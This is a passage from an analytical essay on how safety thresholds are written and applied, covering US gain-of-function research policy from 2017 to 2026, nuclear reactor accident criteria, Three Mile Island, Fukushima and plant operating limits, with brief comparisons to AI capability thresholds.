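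The university said that it had paid for the experiments itself, that NIH grants had only helped to develop tools, and that its own biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved the work. NIH officials said that they should have heard about it beforehand. The university had a strong case under the text of the 2017 framework, because the framework covered proposals that HHS was considering for funding, and nobody had proposed this experiment to HHS. That boundary may not be sensible, since the risk of a pandemic does not depend on who funds the research.

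If HHS had funded the work directly, though, it would have had to decide whether the virus was "enhanced", and the answer depends on which virus it is compared with. The combined virus killed 80% of the infected mice, while the original strain killed all of them and Omicron caused only mild illness. It was therefore weaker than the original but much stronger than Omicron. The framework refers to enhancing "a pathogen" and does not specify which parent counts when there are two. The death rate in mice is also a poor proxy for the danger to humans, because the mice were an unusually sensitive strain. The original virus killed only about one in a hundred infected people.

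AI developers face the same difficulty over baselines when they measure uplift.

### A clearer policy that barely began

Covid had exposed another gap in the rules. It killed a small share of the people it infected, so it might not have counted as "highly virulent". Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that a federal advisory board was proposing to extend reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. The White House addressed this in its policy on *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2024), which it issued in May to replace all the earlier policies.

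The policy sorted research into two categories. Category 1 continued the 2012 approach, with a longer list of agents and a set of worrying outcomes. Category 2 covered work on any pathogen, listed or not, if researchers could reasonably anticipate that it would yield one with pandemic potential. The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* quotes the policy as requiring only that such a pathogen be likely to cause "moderate to severe disease", a lower bar than in 2017. The policy also finally defined "reasonably anticipated". Experts in the field would have to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This is still a standard in Kaplow's sense, but it makes clear that the experts' expectation is what matters and that they need not be certain.

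Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter control, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist more worried about obstructing useful work, also welcomed it, but thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by the same kinds of outcome as the 2012 policy but without limiting it to that policy's fifteen agents.

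NIH had to apply this definition before anyone had written guidance on it. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) encouraged researchers to assess their own portfolios. A second notice in June, which the University of Maine reproduces in part, provided for ending support for projects that met the definition in certain foreign countries and suspending support for those elsewhere. Grantees had 13 days from the notice, until 30 June, to report any further projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*.

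About half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. An experiment that makes the bacterium resistant to a drug can still fit the definition, since drug resistance is one of the listed outcomes.

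### The 2026 prohibition

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of sending it for review. The ban covers work with any biological agent if the work "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are almost the same as those in 2012.

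The action here is as clearly defined as in any of these policies, but the finding that triggers it is one of the most loosely defined. The text does not define "substantial risk". It applies the 2024 definition, which includes the phrase "non-trivial likelihood", to the words "has the potential", which describe a second category of projects. Projects in that category may go ahead if an independent federal review body first finds that they fall outside the ban. Applicants therefore have to distinguish a substantial risk from a merely non-trivial one to know whether their work is banned or can be reviewed.

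According to a footnote, some research will help to develop drugs and vaccines, and this benefit "should be weighed against" the possible harm. Because this weighing is part of the definition, two honest reviewers can agree on every biological fact and still disagree about whether the ban applies. The 2012 policy dealt with part of the problem more simply, by exempting work on immunity that had a clinical or agricultural justification.

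Officials behind the policy describe it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, much like WHO's move away from fixed pairings in its laboratory manual. They had reason to change, since a list would have missed a new coronavirus. But Lipsitch, who wanted strict rules and had praised the 2024 text, now said implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", in a report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hinder the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

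Whether the wording works will depend on guidance from the funding agencies. One part of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it, and another gives them 180. NIH's notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses the 120-day deadline, which passed on 17 November, and keeps the flagged projects paused until the guidance and the review body are both in place. NIH does not appear to have published its guidance by early December 2026. The ban is therefore in force, but the procedure for deciding what it does not cover is not yet working.

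### Relying on the people who do the work

Under all these policies, people with a stake in the project make the first judgement. The 2026 version still starts with the lead researcher, who must declare in writing whether a proposal meets either definition. The institution must now certify the declaration, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of negative declarations each year. A researcher whose work unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false declaration.

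It makes sense to start with the researcher, who usually knows the organism better than any official does. Outsiders would have needed the notebooks to judge the EcoHealth mice. But a researcher who expects a harmless result and wants the grant can honestly conclude that a bad result is too unlikely to mention, and that optimism is harder for an audit to catch than a lie.

Capability thresholds for AI have the same structure. A developer either predicts what a model will be able to do or measures it, usually on its own premises, and then decides whether the result amounts to "meaningful" help with a weapon. Testing is easier for the developer, who can test a finished model repeatedly before release and let outsiders repeat the tests, whereas a biologist has to make a dangerous virus before measuring it. But this helps little if the developer alone chooses the baseline and the method and keeps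 the raw results to itself, as the dispute over the tenfold condition suggests.

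## The accidents a nuclear plant must be designed to survive

Regulators license nuclear plants largely on calculations, because nobody can test a finished power reactor by breaking its largest pipe, whereas a biologist can grow a little of a new virus in a sealed room and study it. Regulators choose a set of accidents in advance, and a company applying for a licence must show that its plant would survive each of them without exposing people outside to more than a fixed dose of radiation. Those accidents, together with the earthquakes, floods and other conditions that the plant must withstand, form its design basis. The result that counts as a pass in each calculation is called an acceptance criterion.

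### Accidents imagined before any had happened

In 1954 the US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. It had no accidents at civilian power plants to learn from, so it could not work out how often they would occur. Its staff and advisers instead chose the worst accident they found believable, called it the maximum credible accident, and made each applicant prove that the public would be protected if it happened.

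For reactors cooled by ordinary water, they settled on a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The chain reaction stops within seconds of a shutdown, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still makes about 45 megawatts, and without water to carry this heat away the fuel eventually melts. A 1957 AEC study estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage if half the radioactive material in a core escaped into the air. The study could not determine how likely such a release was.

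In 1962 the AEC put numbers on the idea in a rule on where companies could build. An applicant had to assume a major accident, in practice one that melted much of the core, and calculate the dose to two hypothetical people. One stood for two hours at the edge of the land the company controlled. The other stayed at the outer edge of a thinly populated zone around that land while the whole radioactive cloud passed. Neither could receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid gland. An American typically receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. The AEC described the limits as reference values for judging a site and did not claim that 25 rem was an acceptable dose for the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, later replaced the two limits with a single total of 25 rem.

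The siting calculation assumed, pessimistically, that the core would melt and, optimistically, that the containment, the steel and concrete building around the reactor, would leak no faster than its designers intended. By the mid-1960s companies were ordering much larger reactors, and the AEC's advisers realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and then through the containment floor. The AEC appointed a task force, and *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) quotes its 1967 conclusion that the core had to stay in place and essentially intact. (A LOCA is a loss-of-coolant accident.) Preventing a melt had become more important than containing one, so the emergency cooling had to work.

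### From general criteria to five limits

The AEC adopted its General Design Criteria in 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50, the main body of its licensing regulations. The 55 criteria cover subjects from fire protection to the containment, and most are standards in Kaplow's sense. Criterion 2 requires designers to allow for the most severe natural events on record for the area, with "sufficient margin" because the records are short and imprecise, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Criterion 35 requires an emergency cooling system that prevents any fuel damage that could interfere with further cooling. The system must do this even if one component fails, and on power from either the grid or the plant's own generators.

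An engineer still needs to know how much damage would interfere with cooling. The AEC answered in January 1974 with five acceptance criteria, which remain in force. The current wording, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, applies to reactors whose uranium oxide pellets sit inside tubes, called cladding, made of zircaloy or ZIRLO, two zirconium alloys.

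| Calculated result after a loss of coolant | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The hottest cladding stays at or below 2,200°F (1,204°C) | Brittle cladding, and a runaway reaction with steam |
| Oxidation nowhere exceeds 17% of the cladding's thickness | Brittle cladding |
| Hydrogen stays within 1% of what the cladding around the fuel would release if all of it reacted | Fire or explosion in the containment |
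| The core keeps a shape that water can cool | Any other damage that blocks the water |
| The core stays cool for as long as its remaining radioactivity requires | Failure after the first minutes or hours |

The company calculates the effects of pipe breaks of different sizes and in different places, up to a clean break of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends, until it is confident it has found the worst case. It can use a computer model that follows the AEC's deliberately pessimistic rules, which for example add 20% to the expected decay heat. Since 1988 it has also been allowed to use a realistic model if it estimates the uncertainty and shows a high probability that the limits would not be exceeded. The calculations describe the real plant only while operators keep to the limits on power and equipment in its licence.

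The rule also covers mistakes in the calculation, since the pass mark applies to a calculated result. A company must report errors at least once a year, or within 30 days if they change the hottest calculated temperature by more than 50°F. The sizes of the errors are added together even when their effects are opposite, so one that raises the result by 30°F and another that lowers it by 30°F count as 60°F and must be reported within 30 days. If the corrected result breaks one of the five limits, the company must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance. The tenfold condition in EcoHealth's grant had no comparable provisions for errors.

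### Where 2,200°F and 17% came from

When the water drains away, the zirconium cladding heats up and reacts with steam, taking up oxygen and releasing hydrogen and heat. The reaction speeds up as the temperature rises, so at some point it can produce heat faster than the steam can remove it. The cladding weakens before then. A brittle oxide layer forms on the surface, with a second brittle layer beneath it, and oxygen also seeps into the inner metal, the only part that can still bear a load.

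When the emergency water returns, a film of steam at first keeps it off the hot tube. The film collapses once the surface has cooled to somewhere between 475 and 600°C, and the sudden chill can shatter a brittle tube. Water flows much less easily through a heap of fragments than between upright rods.

Small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971 put the AEC under pressure to set firm limits, because emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe before it reached the simulated core. The agency issued interim criteria in 1971, which set a temperature limit of 2,300°F. Environmental groups and the Union of Concerned Scientists contested the criteria at public hearings that ran from January 1972 into 1973. Some of the AEC's own experts testified there that they doubted the calculations.

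The oxidation limit came mainly from experiments by Hobson at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as Hache and Chung reconstruct from the hearing records. Hobson heated cladding in steam, dropped it into water, cut it into rings and squashed them, some slowly and some with a blow. Hobson then fitted the pieces back together to see whether the metal had bent before it broke. The Oak Ridge researchers suggested that cladding should still be able to bend at about 135°C, the boiling point of water at the pressure in the core as it refills. At that temperature, the slowly squashed rings lost all ability to bend once the brittle layers took up 44% of the original wall.

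The AEC's staff first proposed 44% as the limit, then replaced it with a quantity that was easier to specify, the share of the wall that would turn to oxide if all the absorbed oxygen formed oxide. Using the Baker-Just equation, a standard formula for the speed of the reaction, they found that cladding reaches 17% on this measure before its brittle layers reach 44%.

The 17% limit is therefore a proxy for the thickness of the brittle layers, which is a proxy for whether a ring bends, which is itself a proxy for whether fuel rods survive in a real core. Later measurements also showed that the Baker-Just formula overstates the reaction at high temperatures. A more accurate formula gives about 13% for cladding that comes out at 17% with Baker-Just, so a company that switched formulas but kept the 17% limit would be allowing more real damage.

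The temperature limit of 2,200°F is related to Hobson's threshold, which held only for cladding heated below that temperature. Hotter metal absorbs more oxygen in its inner layer and turns brittle sooner. The AEC's commissioners wrote that they chose 2,200°F mainly because they believed that keeping the cladding able to bend was "the best guarantee of its remaining intact".

The commissioners also had evidence that cladding survived much more oxidation in tests that simply heated it and plunged it into water. They called the results reassuring but refused to base licences on them, because that would assume detailed knowledge of what happens inside a core during an accident. Later work supports their caution. In the early 1980s Japanese researchers clamped the cladding at both ends during the plunge, as neighbouring parts might in a reactor, and it broke after far less oxidation, though the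 17% limit still appeared adequate. In a French test a rod fell to pieces at about 16% oxidation, just under that limit, but it had reached roughly 1,330°C, well above the temperature limit. Each limit therefore covers cases that the other would miss.

The AEC also enforced the criteria. Unit 1 at Indian Point, near New York, shut down in October 1974 because its emergency cooling did not meet them, and its owner never restarted it. (Engineers could set such limits because zirconium behaves in a furnace much as it does in a reactor, a help that people testing AI models may not have.)

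### What later research on burnt fuel showed

The experiments in the early 1970s used fresh cladding. Companies now leave fuel in a reactor much longer, and the cladding corrodes in the cooling water and absorbs hydrogen, which makes it brittle after less oxidation than the old tests suggested. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new limits to reflect the embrittlement mechanisms that researchers had found. NRC staff gave the commissioners a final draft in March 2016, and the commissioners sent it back in April 2024 without adopting it.

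In 2011, NRC staff checked each operating plant against the new findings and confirmed that it was safe, and they have updated the check every year since. The NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) attributes adequate protection to the present criteria "in conjunction with" these annual assessments. This is sensible engineering, but someone who reads only the regulation would not know that its 17% limit needs the assessments as a supplement.

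Cladding can also fail while it is still soft. It swells and bursts, and heavily used fuel pellets may crumble and fall out through the hole. In 2022 the fuel specialist Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a cap on the share of rods that burst, 1% for a small break and 10% for a large one. The NRC refused in July 2025, finding that the petition gave no adequate technical basis for the percentages and that the German limits Meyer cited concern the release of radioactive material, not the cooling of the core. But it agreed that the present limits do not prevent burst rods from spilling fuel at higher burnup.

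The NRC estimates that, at the burnup it now allows, 1 to 3% of the fuel might escape from the rods in a large break, which it considers too little to threaten cooling. Fuel begins to crumble into fine pieces above a burnup of about 55. Companies want to raise the limit to about 75, according to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026).

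Armstrong and colleagues also explain why the AEC backed up its numerical rules with a fourth criterion, the broader standard that water must be able to cool the core. It was meant to guard against kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen, such as spilled fuel. One weakness of the new research is that its experiments on high-burnup fuel mostly heated samples by 5°C a second, a rate that researchers inherited from early embrittlement studies, but fuel can heat up differently in a real accident.

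The reason for a limit can also become unclear over time. In its 2025 decision the NRC linked the temperature limit to the runaway reaction and the oxidation limit to embrittlement, but in 1973 the commissioners had chosen the temperature limit mainly to prevent embrittlement. Although both are good reasons, anyone who wants to change the temperature limit has to know which harm sets it. Outsiders who ask for a change may also wait a long time for an answer, as the NRC took about eleven years to deny two petitions on the subject in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*.

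### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut them back because a gauge seemed to show that the system was too full. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

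The leak at Three Mile Island was small, and the emergency cooling would have coped with it if the operators had left it running. The licensing analysis covered breaks of many sizes, but it allowed for one failed component and did not consider that operators might misread the accident and turn the cooling down. In its 1979 report, President Carter's commission on the accident criticised the NRC and the industry for concentrating on large breaks and for equating regulatory compliance with safety.

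The commission also found that a similar incident had occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling in the same way. The reactor was running at only 9% power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but no criterion obliged anyone to act on the evidence, and the warning never went out.

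Nearly half of the cladding at Three Mile Island reacted with steam, producing far more hydrogen than the 1% limit allows. The hydrogen burned inside the containment about ten hours after the accident began. But the containment was built to withstand the pressure of a large pipe break, and it held. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about a thousandth of a rem. This is a strong argument in favour of the design basis, because a plant designed for one kind of accident protected the public from another.

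### Counting the chances

Probabilistic risk assessment identifies the ways an accident could begin and estimates how often each would happen and how often each safety system would then fail. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Together, these failures would melt the core once in 10 million years. If a small leak happens once in 100 years and the plant fails to deal with one leak in 1,000, leaks would melt the core once in 100,000 years. That is a hundred times as often, so a regulator who studied only the large pipe break would miss most of the risk.

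Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the first full study of this kind, which the NRC published in 1975. It estimated one core melt in about 20,000 years of reactor operation, whereas the AEC's staff had put the chance of major core damage at one in 100 million a year in 1971. It also found that small leaks and other ordinary faults contributed more to the risk than large breaks. In January 1979, after outside reviewers found that the study had understated its uncertainty, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island, which involved a stuck valve, seemed to support the study's finding about ordinary faults.

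In 1986 the NRC used this kind of reasoning to set goals for how safe a nuclear plant should be. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000, so the first goal allows a plant to add about 5 in 10 million.

Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers use proxies, mainly a core-damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years per reactor. At that limit, the roughly 94 reactors in the United States would have about one core-damaging accident a century.

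The NRC uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough overall. They are not trigger criteria, because no action follows if a plant misses them. In the 1980s, however, the NRC wrote binding rules for two accidents outside the design basis that experience had shown to matter: a reactor failing to shut down when it should, and a plant losing all its alternating-current power.

Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. If each of two backup generators fails once in 100 attempts, both will fail together once in 10,000, unless the same cause can disable both.

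### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the outside electricity supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The emergency generators started, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of them and the switchboards that distributed their power. Only one of the site's thirteen generators could still deliver electricity, and the cores of three reactors melted.

The inquiries by Japan's government, its parliament and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) trace how estimates of the highest tsunami had changed. They measure heights from the reference level of a nearby port.

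| Height | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3.1 metres | The tsunami assumed in the 1966 licence application, based on a wave from Chile that had reached the port in 1960 |
| 5.7 metres | The estimate in 2002, using a newer method |
| 6.1 metres | The estimate in 2009 |
| 10 metres | The ground on which Units 1 to 4 stand |
| 15.7 metres | An internal estimate by the plant's owner in 2008 |
| About 14 to 15 metres | The tsunami of 11 March 2011, according to the IAEA |

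The 2008 estimate was based on a government earthquake panel's 2002 conclusion that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the deep trench off that coast, including stretches with no record of one. Engineers at Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's owner, assumed such an earthquake off Fukushima and calculated the height of the wave. In July 2008 an executive decided to refer the question to a committee of civil engineers and to build nothing in the meantime. The company told the regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

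Specialists disagreed about the panel's conclusion, and Japanese courts later acquitted the executives of criminal negligence. But nobody had decided in advance what kind of estimate would oblige the company to act. Japan's 2006 guidelines told companies to allow for tsunamis they could reasonably expect, even very unlikely ones, and the regulator asked them to recheck their plants. The parliamentary commission found that Tokyo Electric had put off completing its recheck until 2016.

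The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake, and the first estimate of tsunami height there was also about 3 metres. Its owner nevertheless built it on ground nearly 15 metres high. The tsunami reached about 13 metres, so the estimate was just as wrong, but the generous margin protected the plant and its reactors shut down safely.

Another failed assumption was that power would be restored quickly after a total loss of alternating current. Because of it, Japan's guidelines did not require designers to consider a long outage.

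In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for accidents that knock out all their normal power and cooling. Companies bought portable pumps and generators and stocked more in shared depots. The NRC made this permanent in 2019 with a rule on events beyond the design basis, which requires a plant to keep its core cool after such a loss, whatever the cause. This is a sensible response, since portable equipment can be useful even if nobody predicted what would go wrong.

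The rule requires companies to protect the portable equipment only against hazards as severe as those in the original design basis, although the NRC can still require more of a particular plant. The NRC had told every plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards with current methods, and its staff wanted companies to protect the equipment against the new, sometimes higher, figures. The commissioners removed this requirement by three votes to two. This leaves a gap, because a plant would most need the pumps in a flood higher than the old estimate.

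### Reactors that do not use water

The cooling criteria specify the fuel and cladding so narrowly that companies needed exemptions to use M5, a newer zirconium alloy. They are much harder to apply to other kinds of reactor. In some molten-salt designs, for example, the fuel is liquid and has no cladding, so a limit on cladding temperature cannot apply. The siting dose limit is easier to apply to other reactors, because 25 rem does the same harm whichever reactor it comes from.

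In 2020 the NRC endorsed a method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water in which the designer derives the accidents from a risk assessment of that design. Events expected more than once in 100 years are treated as ordinary upsets. Those expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years are design basis events. Rarer events, down to about once in 2 million years, are beyond the design basis but must still be analyzed. The assessment also identifies which equipment must meet the strictest requirements.

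Part 53, a complete set of licensing rules that does not assume any one type of reactor, builds on this approach. Congress ordered it in 2019, and the NRC finished it in March 2026, more than a year before the deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). It took effect on 29 April, and its use is voluntary (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). The older route, Part 50, produced the licences of all but two American commercial reactors, according to Grabaskas (2026) in *DOE NE Regulatory Framework Modernization*.

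### The rewriting of American rules in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the NRC to revise all of its regulations and speed up licensing. The main proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed in July 2026. It would define "design basis event" for the NRC's general licensing rules, which have never had their own definition. In practice, applicants have chosen the accidents they design for from a list that NRC staff use to review large water-cooled reactors.

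A draft guide would sort events by how often they begin. Less frequent events would move into a second category, where companies could use less pessimistic calculations, and some that no regulation names could be excluded as not credible. The AEC's experts also relied on credibility in the 1950s, but the NRC now wants data to support that judgment. The guide would count only the frequency of the first fault, to spare applicants a full risk assessment. This would still cover an accident like Three Mile Island, which began with a common fault, but it works less well for a rare event that disables everything at once. The guide treats floods and other natural hazards separately, with thresholds based on existing practice, so the length and quality of the records will matter a great deal there.

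Other parts of the proposal would loosen the criteria themselves. Companies could depart from the General Design Criteria without asking for an exemption and could propose alternatives to the acceptance criteria. They could also change some methods of calculation without the NRC's prior approval if they ran an acceptable programme for checking their models. The NRC argues, plausibly, that the present rule discourages companies from replacing old methods with more accurate ones. But the formula used affects how strict the 17% limit is, so whoever controls the method also has some control over the criterion.

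The proposal also covers fuel that spills from burst rods, the problem Meyer raised. The NRC expects the whole package to save the industry and itself $1.86 billion. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final version for 23 November 2026, although the proposal came out about ten weeks later than planned.

Another July proposal removes the term "as low as reasonably achievable", the long-standing principle that companies should keep radiation doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency wanted to get away from an "open ended" expectation, according to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. For radiation doses, the NRC is giving up this open-ended standard in favour of fixed limits, while for reactor design it is letting companies replace fixed requirements with case-by-case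 arguments about risk. Each change may be defensible, but both reduce what companies have to do.

In September the NRC proposed grading earthquake requirements by risk (Hale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In October it finished a rule that lets companies support an application with test data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has authorised. Hale (2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*) calls this the first major change to reactor rules that the agency had completed under the order.

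The NRC is making most of these changes through a formal procedure, publishing the texts and its reasons and allowing a period for comment. This makes them much easier to follow than a criterion reinterpreted in private, though the President's order set the direction and the deadlines before anyone had commented.

In November the agency also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert body that Congress created to review reactor safety. The committee will concentrate on new designs and emerging safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This committee pressed the AEC about molten cores in 1966, when large reactors were new and would have qualified for review under the narrower remit. An old plant with an outdated flood estimate would qualify only if someone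 had already recognised the problem as an emerging safety issue.

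## Operating limits and construction tests in nuclear plants

The accident calculations behind a nuclear licence hold only while the plant stays in the condition the engineers assumed. If they assumed two working sets of emergency pumps and the operators run the reactor for a year with one, nobody has shown that it would survive a broken pipe. Every American operating licence therefore includes technical specifications, which are the criteria in nuclear regulation most like a tripwire. They set out what equipment must work, what readings are allowed, and how long the operators have to fix a problem before they must shut down.

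### Limits with a clock

The strictest operating limits are the safety limits, which protect physical barriers such as the fuel cladding. Under section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, operators who exceed a safety limit must shut the reactor down and get the NRC's authorisation before restarting it. This rarely happens, because engineers must set the automatic protection to act before the reactor reaches the limit.

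Operators deal far more often with limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest levels of equipment performance at which the plant may run. These conditions come from the safety analysis. In an NRC example, the analysis assumes a coolant pressure of at most 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specification sets the same limit. When a plant does not meet a limiting condition, the operators must shut it down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. Surveillance requirements list the tests that show whether the plant still meets the conditions.

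Emergency cooling is a typical case. A plant usually has two separate sets of pumps, either of which could cool the core alone. The safety analysis assumes that one set fails at the worst moment, so the limiting condition requires both to be in working order. If a pump breaks, the specifications commonly give the crew 72 hours to repair it. If they don't finish in time, they have six hours to stop the chain reaction and another six to bring the temperature down.

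The 72-hour limit is a somewhat arbitrary compromise between the risk of running without a spare pump and the strain of stopping the reactor. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, the chance of a break in any given three days is about 1 in 1.2 million, and the remaining pumps would probably work. Because the limit was set in advance, a crew with a financial reason to keep running does not have to weigh these risks each time a pump fails. The crew also does not have to show that the plant is dangerous, because the 72 hours begin when the spare is lost.

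### A leak as the operators meet it

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, had a specification that limited leaks from the reactor's cooling system. A little of the high-pressure water always escapes through seals and valves, so the specification allowed some leakage from known sources and up to one gallon a minute from unknown ones. It allowed none through the metal wall of the system. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general, the operators had to shut down completely within 30 hours if they identified such a leak. The reason given in the specification, as quoted by Collins (2001) in *Issuance of an Order for Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1*, was that even a tiny leak might be a sign of "an impending gross failure".

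This criterion has every part that a criterion fixed in advance needs and no vague adverbs, but the leakage is difficult to measure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes how operators look for leaks. They estimate how much water the system should contain, then subtract the amount it does contain and whatever they have collected from known leaks. The remainder is the unidentified leakage, which varies from day to day and can be negative.

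One gallon a minute is 1,440 gallons a day. Davis-Besse's owner later estimated that the leak that did the damage there was 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day, which the crew could not distinguish from ordinary variation. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, similar leaks came to less than a gallon a year. The written limit was zero, but the 30-hour clock could hardly ever start while the reactor was running, because operators could find such leaks only by looking at the metal during a shutdown.

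### Checking that the builders built what was licensed

Before any of these limits apply, someone has to check that the finished plant matches its design. Under the older rules, Part 50, a company gets a construction permit and later applies separately for an operating licence, so a dispute about the design can reopen after the company has spent billions. Part 52 lets the NRC grant one combined licence to build and operate the plant. In exchange, the licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must perform and the acceptance criteria the results must meet. By law, meeting the criteria has to be "necessary and sufficient" for reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to its licence. An entry might specify a pump, a test of it, and the water flow required to pass.

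Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process. Its licence originally had 875 entries, 819 from the standard design and 56 specific to the site, according to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3*. The company, Southern Nuclear, did the work for each entry and sent the NRC a notice explaining how the result met the criterion. NRC staff read every notice, checked that it repeated the licence's wording exactly, and rejected those with too little information.

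This was a review of paperwork, so the staff also selected about 37% of the entries for inspection, favouring those where an inspection was most likely to reveal a serious flaw. Of the 121 findings inspectors made during construction, 64 concerned specific entries, and the staff gave all of these the lowest grade of significance. The only two findings graded higher concerned electrical work, including safety cables that ran less than an inch from ordinary ones. The NRC did not class either as material to an acceptance criterion, so checking the list alone might not have revealed them.

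Even after an entry was closed, the company had to notify the NRC if new information undermined the basis for closing it, and show that the plant still met the criterion. This happened with three entries. The staff could also withdraw their own determination.

When Southern Nuclear reported on 29 July 2022 that it had finished, the licence had 398 entries, fewer than half the original number. At the company's request, the NRC had approved amendments and exemptions that merged entries, removed duplicates and changed the content of some. A shorter list does not mean an easier test, since one entry can cover what three did before. To find out whether a criterion became easier, a reader has to go through the amendments, which the NRC publishes. The licence was on amendment 188 by then. The company needed approval for each change before it could rely on the new wording.

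The law gives the final finding to the commissioners, who delegated it to the staff in 2013. Andrea Veil, the director of the NRC's reactor office, told the commissioners on 1 August that the review was complete. She signed the finding, which took effect on 3 August and allowed Southern Nuclear to load fuel. The staff needed only five days after the company's last notice because they had judged entries one at a time throughout construction. Once the finding was made, the list stopped being binding and the technical specifications took effect.

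### Lawful ways to depart from a criterion

A company that cannot or does not want to meet a criterion has four main options.

| Route | What it allows | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption (section 50.12) | One plant need not meet a particular regulation | The NRC | The request and the NRC's published reasons |
| Licence amendment (sections 50.90 to 50.92) | A change to the licence, including its technical specifications | The NRC, after public notice and a chance to ask for a hearing | The application, a safety evaluation and a numbered amendment |
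| Enforcement discretion | A short period of operation outside a specification | NRC staff, sometimes within hours | The company's request and a letter from the NRC |
| Change under section 50.59 | A change to the plant or its procedures without prior approval | The company | A written evaluation that the company keeps, and a summary to the NRC at least every two years |

To grant an exemption, the NRC must find that it poses no undue risk and that special circumstances exist, for instance that applying the rule would not serve its purpose. The NRC granted the exemptions for M5 cladding on this ground.

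If the 72 hours are about to run out and the spare part is due the next day, the NRC can use enforcement discretion. This lets it agree not to enforce the specification for a short time, provided that staying in operation is no riskier than shutting down. This waiver is fairly well designed. It leaves the specification unchanged, so the same time limit applies the next time a pump breaks.

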